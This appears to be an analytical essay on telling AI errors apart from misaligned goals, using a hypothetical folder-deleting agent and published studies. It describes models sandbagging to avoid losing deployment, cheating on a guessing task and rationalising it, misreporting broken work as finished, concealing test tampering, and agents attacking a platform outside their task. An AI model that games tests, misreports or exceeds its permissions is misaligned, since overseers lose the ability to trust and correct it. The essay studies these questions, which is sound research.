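| Reading the chain of thought | Explanations worth testing from ones with no support in the text | A reason that drove the action from one that merely accompanied it |
| Varying the effort or the gain | A choice that depends on costs from a fixed false belief about the task | Avoiding effort from losing track during a longer job |
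| Asking about the case in the third person | A lasting false belief from other explanations | Knowledge the model used from knowledge that the question brought to mind |
| Offering a chance to hide the action | A model that hides its work, if it does so, from one that sees nothing to hide | Ignorance from open rule-breaking or suspicion of a test, if it hides nothing |
| Requiring a written self-check | Inability from an ability that the model wasn't using | A missing inference from fear of discovery or new information about the user's wishes |
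| Removing the conflict between two instructions | A wish to survive from a wish to finish the task | A wish to finish from uncertainty about priorities |
| Deleting a line from the prompt | A line that affects the behavior from one that doesn't | A line that prompted an inference from one that changed what mattered to the model |
| Clarifying the instructions | Simple confusion from a drive strong enough to survive a clear instruction | Confusion from a weaker drive that the new instruction outweighs, because clearer wording can change motivation as well as understanding |

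## Which explanation should be presumed when the tests are inconclusive?

Suppose the company has tested the backup agent and still can't tell whether it overlooked the link or cared too little about the backups. The company has to write something in its incident log and decide whether the agent may go on deleting folders. A presumption tells it which explanation to assume in the meantime. Some AI researchers think that an alarming action should count as an ordinary error until someone shows otherwise. The case for this presumption rests mostly on experience with language models, unlike the case for principles of charity, which rests on what it takes to interpret an agent at all.

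### The case for presuming a mistake

Researchers who have looked closely at alarming behavior in language models have usually found a fairly harmless explanation. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, noticed that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models refused to help with some safety research, including work on making AI systems less inclined to preserve themselves. Anthropic investigated similar refusals in Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model may have mistaken the requests for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one particular tool, but violated that instruction when the tool turned out to be corrupted. This looked like deliberate deception, but it stopped once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.

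Singh and colleagues, who investigated Kimi's shortcuts, have collected ten cases like these, but not all of them involve mistakes. Anthropic traced some reckless actions by its model Claude Mythos Preview to an overzealous drive to finish the user's task, which outweighed concern about the risks. That is much less worrying than a plan to escape control, but it is still a different ranking of aims. The ten cases are therefore better evidence against sinister goals than for faulty inferences.

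They are also weak evidence of how often such explanations are right, because the researchers chose them to show that harmless explanations exist. Even a random sample of ten cases would leave the rate very uncertain. If one alarming action in ten came from a misaligned goal, the chance of finding none in ten investigations would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If investigators also failed to recognize half of the misaligned goals they met, the chance would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

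A presumption of error can also limit false alarms in a count of incidents. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for real incidents of scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) and related behavior. They had a language model score each post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, which was usually a screenshot of a conversation. They instructed the model to "default to mundane error" when it was unclear whether the behavior was scheming or a mundane error. Of the 183,420 posts that reached this stage, 895 scored at least 5, the minimum for an incident to count. Those posts described 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

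The default is sensible here because nobody can rerun the incident in a screenshot with a different prompt. But it did not limit the count to cases with evidence of a different goal. In one incident, Claude deleted a Downloads folder through unchecked symbolic links, which are file-system entries that point to other locations. The backup agent did nearly the same thing. Shaffer Shane and colleagues count an action as misaligned if it departs from what the user intended, such as deleting valuable data, so an incident can qualify without any evidence of why it happened. They call the 698 incidents "scheming-related" for this reason, and 516 of them scored exactly 5.

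Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, ask for similar caution in experiments. They separate evidence of what a model does, evidence of what its behavior leads to, and evidence of why it behaves that way. They would treat claims about intent as unsupported without the third kind, which requires interventions and tests of rival explanations. One of their experiments shows how easily weaker evidence can mislead. They took probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception from a model's internal activity and tried them on honest material, such as open sarcasm or a translation of somebody else's lie, and the probes often classified it as deceptive.

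This standard should apply to mistakes too. "The agent overlooked the link" is also a claim about why something happened, and failing to show that a model meant to do harm does not show that it was confused. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) warns that if people infer misalignment from bad outcomes, it becomes an untestable explanation for any failure. He would judge a system against intentions fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges an action by what was knowable at the time. But "error" can also become untestable if every bad action counts as one and no evidence can overturn the presumption.

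### The dispute over o3

A public exchange in 2026 between Aditya Singh and the researcher Bronson Schoen shows how this can happen. Singh and colleagues had given a math test to two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. According to a file that came with the test, the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50 percent on arithmetic, and would train it to forget the subject. Both models sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Their goal may have been to be deployed or to keep their abilities. Or they may have taken the file as a hint that the user wanted a low score, and R1's chain of thought often showed confusion about this.

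The researchers tried two sets of changes. In the first, they removed a sentence in which the user mentioned wanting to see whether the model could be deployed, marked the warning as a note for developers, and made the file longer so that the warning looked less like an instruction. In the second, they moved the warning to a log of past edits, with a note that the policy still applied but that models weren't supposed to see it during the test. A high score would still have prevented the model's deployment, so a model with the goal of being deployed had as much reason as before to underperform. With either set of changes, both models largely stopped sandbagging. Singh and colleagues wrote that ambiguous instructions fully explained the sandbagging.

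Another result is harder to interpret. When the researchers added only a statement that they wanted an accurate picture of the model's maximum ability, R1 still underperformed fairly often. Its reasoning sometimes acknowledged the statement, then concluded that it should miss some questions anyway to be deployed. The researchers thought R1 was giving the file more weight than the statement. They may be right, but a model that wanted to be deployed could have reasoned the same way.

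Schoen objected to the conclusion about o3. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an earlier paper he had worked on, tested o3 in a similar environment with many different consequences for a high score. o3 underperformed when a high score would prevent its deployment or lead to the removal of its knowledge, but not when it would have one of several unrelated consequences included for comparison. If o3 took any warning about high scores as a hint to score low, it should have underperformed in those cases too.

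Singh replied that the model might also be confused only when deployment is at stake. If the user wants to see whether a model can be deployed, and the file says that high scorers won't be, the model might infer that the user wants a low score. A warning that developers would lose their jobs wouldn't suggest this. Schoen then produced results from prompts that didn't mention deployment. With many of them, o3 still underperformed when its deployment or knowledge was at stake, but not when the consequences were unrelated. Singh agreed that this answered his objection.

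He also said that he regretted the sentence saying ambiguity fully explained the behavior, and offered to remove it. His team had written elsewhere that they were less sure about o3 because they couldn't read its full chain of thought, but he remained confident about R1. Schoen claimed only that confusion couldn't explain *all* of o3's sandbagging, and Singh found it plausible that o3 wanted deployment to some extent. They still disagreed about how strong the evidence for this was, and about what it means when a change to the prompt removes a behavior.

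#### Finding a prompt that works

Like Palisade's researcher in the dispute over shutdown, Schoen thought that investigators can nearly always find a change to the prompt that removes a misbehavior. They can then say that the model was confused. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a clarification stops the behavior with probability 0.9 if the model was confused and 0.2 if its goal was to be deployed. If researchers consider the two explanations equally likely, try one clarification and it works, the probability of confusion rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 percent.

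Suppose researchers try up to ten different clarifications and report only that one of them worked. If the attempts are independent, at least one is almost certain to work on a confused model, but at least one will also work 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰) on a model whose goal is deployment. The report should therefore raise the probability of confusion from 50 percent to only about 53 percent.

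Singh answered that his team hadn't searched in this way. They had designed the changes to clarify what the user wanted without telling the model not to sandbag, and had developed them on R1 before applying them unchanged to o3. This is a good reply to the charge of searching, but it doesn't show that the 0.2 is low enough. A model that wanted deployment might also have stopped sandbagging because the changes made the warning less noticeable or took away the model's excuse.

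If o3 did need an excuse, the two teams' results would be compatible. It may underperform only when it has something to lose *and* can interpret the instructions as permission, in which case removing either condition would stop the behavior. Schoen believes that models often reason themselves into thinking that the user wanted what they were already going to do. If o3 did this, its false belief about the user would come partly from its own goal, and an explanation that mentioned only the confusion would leave out that cause. A developer who accepted that explanation might clarify this one prompt and then see the same behavior wherever another instruction was vague.

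### Should capable models get less benefit of the doubt?

One argument against presuming a mistake is that a mistake becomes less believable as models improve. A weak model might easily fail to see that deleting folder 7 destroys the backups, but a model that can manage a large software project presumably sees it. The earlier calculation gives this some support. It put the probability of a mistake at about 88 percent for an agent that overlooks links 40 percent of the time. If a better agent overlooks them only 4 percent of the time, and the company is still 95 percent sure of its priorities beforehand, the probability falls to 0.038 ÷ (0.038 + 0.05), or about 43 percent.

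But general ability is a poor guide to how often an agent will miss one particular inference. Models are strong at some tasks and surprisingly weak at others that look easier. People also give better models longer jobs. An agent that makes a serious slip in one step out of 1,000 will make at least one in about 5 percent of 50-step jobs. A successor that is ten times more reliable but works on 1,000-step jobs will make at least one in about 10 percent of them. Hägele and colleagues also found that errors become less consistent over longer sequences of actions, which suggests that accidents won't disappear.

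A model may also have an ability and not use it. In another of Singh and colleagues' tests, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number by questioning a program that often gave wrong answers, but it could cheat by reading the number from a file. Whether it cheated depended heavily on the first few paragraphs of its reasoning, which it wrote before trying anything. The model had the same abilities in every run, but small differences at the start affected which ones it used.

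Two reports from the summer of 2026 show that even some of the most capable models of the time could have badly mistaken beliefs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models that broke into real organizations' systems during security tests mostly believed those systems were part of a simulation. The company saw no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face despite recognizing that it was outside their task. They apparently wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked, and they were wrong about what it checked. But they weren't mistaken about whether the attack was allowed, so finding a false belief somewhere in an agent's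 reasoning isn't enough to explain its action as a mistake.

The argument from capability is also based only on how a well-meaning agent changes as it improves. A more capable agent with a misaligned goal should be better at choosing when to act on it, so it may avoid deleting a customer's only backups where the company is sure to notice. Suppose this lowers its probability of deleting folder 7 from 1 to 0.1, while better reasoning lowers a well-meaning agent's probability from 0.4 to 0.04. The weights are then 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038 for a mistake and 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 for a misaligned goal. The probability of a mistake is about 88 percent, the same as for the weaker agents.

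Greater capability doesn't make a model's apparent mistakes safer to excuse, because an agent that chooses when to act on a bad goal will prefer actions that look like accidents. Whether an action looks like a crime or an accident would then be weak evidence of whether the model's goal is bad. Greater capability therefore doesn't consistently favor either explanation. But it increases the need to measure how often a model misses the inference in question when it has nothing to gain, and it usually makes overlooking a misaligned goal more harmful.

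### Acting without knowing

The company doesn't have to decide which explanation is true before it does something about the deletion. Suppose that a needless response costs 1 unit, for instance in work that the agent would have done safely, and that failing to respond to a misaligned goal costs 20. Let *p* now be the probability of a misaligned goal, and assume that the response prevents the whole loss. Responding then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 1, and doing nothing has an expected cost of 20*p*. Responding is better when

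20*p* > 1 − *p*, so *p* > 1/21, or about 5 percent.

If the company is 88 percent sure that the agent made a mistake, *p* is 0.12. The expected loss is 2.4 from doing nothing and 0.88 from responding, so the company should respond even though it thinks the response is probably unnecessary. For the same reason, a record of harmless explanations gives only limited support for doing nothing. If one case in ten involved a misaligned goal, the rate would be well above the threshold for responding, yet ten harmless cases in a row would still occur often.

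The threshold depends on the response. In general, the company should respond when *p* is above *c* ÷ (*c* + *L*), where *c* is the cost of a needless response and *L* is the loss that a needed one prevents. The costs in this table are invented, and each response is considered on its own.

| Response | Cost if needless | Loss prevented if needed | Worthwhile when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a second check before each deletion | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |
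| Take away permission to delete | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Stop using the agent | 10 | 20 | 33% |

With *p* at 12 percent, the first two responses are worthwhile but the third is not. If the agent had access to much more, so that stopping its use could prevent a loss of 200, the threshold for stopping it would also fall to about 5 percent. The company would then have reason to act more strongly against a more capable agent, even if its opinion of that agent's goals hadn't changed.

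Shaffer Shane and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning when they built their search. Before the strict scoring, a cheaper language model screened about 3.4 million posts, and its instructions had the opposite default: "When in doubt, rate it higher." An irrelevant post that got through would only be checked again, but nobody would see a relevant post again once the model had discarded it. At the scoring stage, counting an ordinary error as scheming would have distorted the published figures. The researchers could use both rules without changing their minds about how common scheming was.

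Gupta and colleagues also accept that action doesn't always require strong evidence. They acknowledge the objection that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. In their view, evidence of behavior alone can justify monitoring, further investigation and incident reports. They oppose describing uncertain evidence as settled, partly because repeated exaggeration would make people less likely to believe a real warning. By this standard, the company could write "cause unknown, probably an overlooked link" in its log and, on the same day, take away the agent's permission to delete.

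Precautions have drawbacks that a calculation for one incident can miss. Reviewers who handle hundreds of false alarms may check each alarm less carefully. The figure of 20 is also a guess, and someone who can imagine a loss of any size can justify nearly any response to a very small probability. Some responses also destroy evidence. If the company immediately retrains the agent to stop deleting linked folders, it may never learn whether it has corrected an oversight or taught an agent with a different goal to avoid one kind of deletion.

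For that reason, the company should usually start with a response it can reverse and keep a copy of the agent, its instructions and the files it saw. Further tests can be valuable even after the company has taken precautions. In the example with *p* at 12 percent, responding has an expected loss of 0.88, all of it from the chance that the response is needless. A test that settled the question before the company responded would avoid that loss, so it would be worth up to 0.88 to the company. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies across the industry to do something similar by logging incidents systematically and investigating the most serious ones for the motives behind them and for how training and deployment produced those motives.

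## Is there always a fact about which explanation is right?

An investigator who writes "cause unknown" in an incident log assumes there is something to find out. If the company wiped the server before anyone could rerun the backup agent, it might never learn whether the agent overlooked the link or cared too little about the backups. One explanation could still be true and the other false. But it is also possible that neither explanation is uniquely correct. Philosophers call this indeterminacy, and no further evidence could remove it. Similarly, if a color is halfway between red and orange, measuring its wavelength more precisely won't tell us whether it is really red.

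Some sequence of calculations led the agent to delete folder 7, but the facts about the agent may not always determine whether it made a mistake or had a different goal. Whether they do depends partly on what it takes for a system to have a desire.

### When two interpretations tie

As Lederman and Mahowald describe them, interpretationists think that whether an ascription of beliefs and desires is true depends only on how well it explains behavior. On this view, if two ascriptions explained everything equally well, there would be no fact about which was right.

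Such ties are rarer than they might seem, because the behavior to be explained includes what the system would do in other situations. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a closely related view, dispositionalism, on which having a belief or desire means having suitable dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. If the agent would have spared folder 12 after reading a plain warning, that counts in favor of a mistake even if nobody ever gives it the warning. There would then be a fact about which explanation is right, even though the company wouldn't know it.

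Interpretationists also don't accept every explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any goal is compatible with any behavior, given a suitable planner, but most of these pairs of goal and planner make the agent absurdly irrational or don't make its behavior any easier to predict. The right explanation is indeterminate only if two *good* explanations predict the same behavior in every possible situation.

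The backup agent could be a case of this kind. Suppose it deletes the folder unless it has read, in its own reasoning or elsewhere, that doing so would destroy linked backups. It may want to keep the backups but notice an indirect loss only when it reads about one. Or it may notice every indirect loss but care only about those it reads about. Both explanations predict the same action in every situation. Asking the agent what the deletion would destroy doesn't help tell them apart, because if it answers correctly, it has then read about the loss in its own answer.

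Lewis's principles of charity and rationalization don't clearly settle this case either, because they again support different explanations. An interpretationist could still choose between the two by arguing that a lapse of attention is less strange than a desire that depends on a line of text. But one who found the explanations equally good would have to accept that there is no fact about which is right.

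The company could accept that, since it would know exactly when its backups were in danger. Any particular retraining would also have a definite effect on the agent's behavior. But if the agent then spared all linked backups, there might be no fact about whether the company had corrected a mistake or replaced a goal.

### Looking for the answer inside the system

Representationalists, including Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, think a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. Two agents could then behave identically in every possible situation even though one makes a mistake and the other has a different goal. To find out which explanation fits the backup agent, we would ask whether anything inside it represents the loss before any text mentions the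 loss.

Research on the Othello model shows how one might check. The model learned only from lists of moves, but probes could read from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this doesn't show that the model uses a representation of the board. Its activity might only record the moves, and the probe might compute the board from them. Researchers therefore edit the internal state that seems to represent a square. If the model's next moves then fit the altered board, that is strong evidence that the model uses that state.

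The company could try the same with folder 7, if it could identify a state that represents the loss of the backups.

| State representing the loss, before any text mentions it | Result of editing | Natural conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Adding it makes the agent spare the folder | The agent overlooked the loss |
| Present | Removing it makes the agent readier to delete, though it deletes either way | The agent gave the loss too little weight |
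| Present | Removing it makes no difference to the choice | Unclear |

The last row is a problem for the representationalist. An agent that didn't care about backups could believe it would lose them without this affecting its choice. But an agent that cared about them but failed to use the information could have a state with just as little effect on its choice. The company could check whether the state affects anything else, such as the agent's answers to questions. If it did, the agent might have a fragmented belief, or a belief about something it didn't mind losing. We would then need to know what role a state must play to count as a belief available for a choice, and we couldn't learn that by looking more closely at the state.

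Goldstein and Levinstein think the representationalist has an easier task than the interpretationist, because researchers can inspect every part of a language model. That seems right for the first two rows of the table. But they also ask whether internal representations count as beliefs if they don't guide behavior stably across prompts. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises the similar worry that a model may be "split-brained". It might have a thought at one point in a text and lack it at another, or one circuit might drive an action while another represents a negative judgment of it. If the backup agent were like this, researchers could understand its internals very well and still find some support for both explanations.

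### Are a model's goals stable enough?

If a model has no stable goals, we can't explain its action as serving a different goal or as a mistaken attempt to serve the apparent one. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but they leave open whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for the models to have desires.

One experiment used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. Coding agents provide richer evidence, because they divide a large job into parts, test their work and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants to complete the job.

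However, the user's prompt sets the agent's goal, and each session typically starts without any memory of earlier ones. Training, standing instructions and the user's requests can also conflict, so the agent's apparent goals may be a patchwork. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat, since a slight change in wording can greatly change what a model does.

They suggest two possible replies. One is that each session produces a separate agent, so a model playing chess has the goal of winning and no goal involving the poem it wrote yesterday in another session. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the varied behavior, and that a model's outputs differ because they don't always express its beliefs.

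Either reply might show that models have desires, but each makes it harder to tell which desire was behind a particular action. Suppose a new prompt creates a new agent. If the company adds a warning about folder 7 and the agent spares it, the company has learned about a different agent from the one that deleted the folder. This could be true even if the edit is small, since the problem of instability is that small edits sometimes change a great deal. If the agent's goal is instead to please the user, it may have deleted folder 7 because it thought the company would be pleased with the space, and it may spare folder 12 because it thinks the company will be pleased to keep its data. Without independent evidence of what the agent thinks will please the company, this goal is compatible with almost anything it does.

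Goldstein and Levinstein call for experiments on how stable models' strategies in games are when the prompt changes. They also mention, but don't pursue, the possibility that language models are so unlike existing minds that there is no determinate fact about how our concepts apply to them. In that case it might be better to design new concepts.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the ascription of attitudes more directly in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). According to Goldstein and Levinstein's summary, they argue that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Errors need not undermine this argument, since a wrong answer is still an answer and a bad suggestion about which folder to delete is still a suggestion. One wrong prescription doesn't show that a doctor has no wish to heal, and we could reason the same way about the backup agent.

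But a navigation app also answers questions and suggests routes, and if it sends a driver down a flooded road, few people would think there must be a fact about whether it misjudged the danger or didn't care. A defender could reply that language models do far more than navigation apps. Then the evidence for a goal is that additional behavior, not the ability to make suggestions, and we still have to show that it supports the goal of keeping the backups over the goal of freeing space.

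### Kimi's two verdicts on one action

The question arises for a real model in the secret-number task. The program that Kimi K2 Thinking had to question was right only 70 percent of the time, and Kimi cheated in about 77 percent of runs, typically by reading the number from a file. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked Kimi afterwards whether reading the file was legitimate. Kimi said yes 80 percent of the time when asked at the end of the same run about what it had just done, but never when shown the record in a new prompt and asked in the third person.

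The researchers call the first-person answers rationalization. If Kimi knew that it was breaking the rules and made excuses later, then it had a different goal, because it ranked getting the number above following the rules. Its earlier reasoning gives this some support. The phrase "But maybe we can cheat" often appeared there, so Kimi seems to have had some idea that its plan wasn't allowed. Kimi also cheated far less when the program always answered correctly and an honest search was sure to succeed, which suggests that it read the file for a purpose. But people also talk of cheating when they look for a trick in a puzzle, and Kimi sometimes treated the task as that kind of puzzle when the researchers presented it as a casual guessing game. They also note that questions asked afterwards show only what Kimi thinks on reflection, not what it intended when it acted.

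Kimi may instead have had the right standard, which it showed when judging the record in a new prompt, but failed to apply it while looking for the number. That could explain why it read the file, but it doesn't explain the first-person answers so well. The researchers asked directly about legitimacy, which should have brought the standard to mind, just as a question about matches and gasoline should have helped Smith, but Kimi usually approved of its action anyway. To keep this explanation, we would have to add something, perhaps that the arguments Kimi had already written in that run continued to influence it.

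Or Kimi may have had no stable judgment about the file. One reader who commented on the study argued that there is no fixed fact about what Kimi "really thinks", only a calculation whose result depends on the framing. The reader added that it can be reasonable to trust your own actions more than a stranger's, but that a drop from 80 percent to 0 looks more like a switch than a bias. If the reader is right, it might be neither true nor false that Kimi knew it was doing wrong.

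This conclusion is stronger than the results support. Kimi's answers were fairly consistent within each framing, and completely consistent in the third person, but its verdict differed between the two. An interpretationist could still ascribe a definite attitude to it, that its own shortcuts are acceptable and other models' are not. Plenty of people have double standards like that. A gap between conduct and self-description also need not be a passing effect of wording. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, studied models that had become broadly harmful after training on narrow sets of bad examples. Some of these models described themselves in ways that matched their harmful behavior, while others did not.

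More experiments could narrow the possibilities. Researchers could give Kimi another model's record in a new prompt and tell it that the work was its own. If Kimi approved, its judgment would seem to depend mostly on whose action it was. If it disapproved, its approval in the original runs probably depended on something else about being in the middle of the run. The commenter suggested asking about "a model like you", to see whether approval declines gradually between the two framings or disappears at once. We would learn more about Kimi's later judgments from these tests, but they would be only indirect evidence of whether it used any judgment about the rules when it opened the file.

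The rationalization reading currently has the most support, because references to cheating appeared in Kimi's output before it cheated. This support is modest and applies only to the runs in which the word appeared, so the same explanation may not hold for every run in the 77 percent.

### Can a pattern supply the answer?

The researchers who developed model forensics know that a model may not have coherent, humanlike motives. They hope to get around this by defining a motivation as any simple, easily described factor that helps explain what a model does in many different situations. This is close to interpretationism and shares one of its advantages, which is that researchers can look for motivations without first deciding which circuit represents the model's real opinion.

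The definition doesn't fully separate goals from mistakes, though. "It overlooks links between folders" is simple and might explain the agent's behavior on hundreds of servers, but it describes a flaw in reasoning, not something the agent wants. The definition separates lasting causes from flukes, but to identify a goal, we also need to know whether the behavior adapts to bring about some result, for instance by changing when a different action would free more space.

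A model may pursue only the appearance of success because it is misaligned or because it lacks ability. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that telling these apart from single runs is very difficult, and "maybe undefined". But if the behavior becomes more or less common depending on the task's difficulty, the level of oversight or the model's own interest, researchers could "define a compelling answer that way".

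*why do models task game* follows this suggestion, and one of its cases shows why there may be no right answer for a single run. DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a dashboard's charts load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. It was supposed to mark its work as ready only if it met both requirements. The automatic test for them was out of service, and the model knew this. It got the time down to 224 milliseconds with the output unchanged. Another version took 143 milliseconds, but only 7.7 percent of its output matched the original.

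Early in the run, the model wrote that the output was meant to stay the same, and it twice undid changes that altered it. Later it wrote that the instructions didn't explicitly require the output to match, and that the new look might be considered a feature. It chose the faster version and didn't mention the damage when it described its changes. We could say that it knew what the user wanted but put passing first, or that by the time it acted, it had talked itself into a false belief about what the user wanted. The text of the run contains evidence for both, and perhaps neither "it knew" nor "it didn't know" fits what happened.

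Patterns over many runs rule out some explanations. DeepSeek's tendency to make unfinished work look finished depended on what it believed about oversight, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether it would get points for partial success. A crude habit wouldn't adapt in these ways. But the researchers are unsure how much of the misreporting comes from an intention to deceive, because the model's reasoning often contains no such plan, only a remark that it will now summarize its work. They also don't say what share of these cases its beliefs about oversight explain.

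There can be a good explanation for a model's pattern of behavior even if there is none for a particular run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model cheats in 20 of 100 runs when nobody is checking and in 5 of 100 when somebody is. We can say that the model takes advantage of weak oversight. If checking never causes cheating, about 15 of the 20 dishonest runs happened because nobody was checking. To find out whether a particular run was one of those 15, we would have to know how it would have gone under supervision. The company could repeat the run with the same random numbers and a different prompt, but the result might depend on a detail unrelated to the model's goals, such as the order in which the software lists the possible next words.

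Sometimes researchers don't find a simple pattern either. Singh and colleagues gave several models a note explaining that somebody had tampered with a test, and recorded how often each model concealed the tampering. DeepSeek R1's behavior was fairly easy to describe. It concealed the tampering 47 percent of the time when the note came from an earlier copy of itself, and 7 percent of the time when a whistleblowing developer was responsible. With DeepSeek v3.2, the effect of who had tampered seemed to depend on why they did it, and the researchers would not have been confident predicting the result for a new combination of the two. A simple explanation may still turn up. If none exists, v3.2 has no motivation here in the forensic researchers' sense, and asking which goal its concealment served would be misleading.

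The imagined backup agent has the opposite problem. It spares linked backups only when it reads about the loss. That pattern is simple, and the only thing left undecided is whether to call it a failure to notice or a failure to care. The company can require the agent to list everything a deletion would destroy before carrying it out. Ordinarily this would help only if the agent had made a mistake, but for this agent it would protect the backups under either description.
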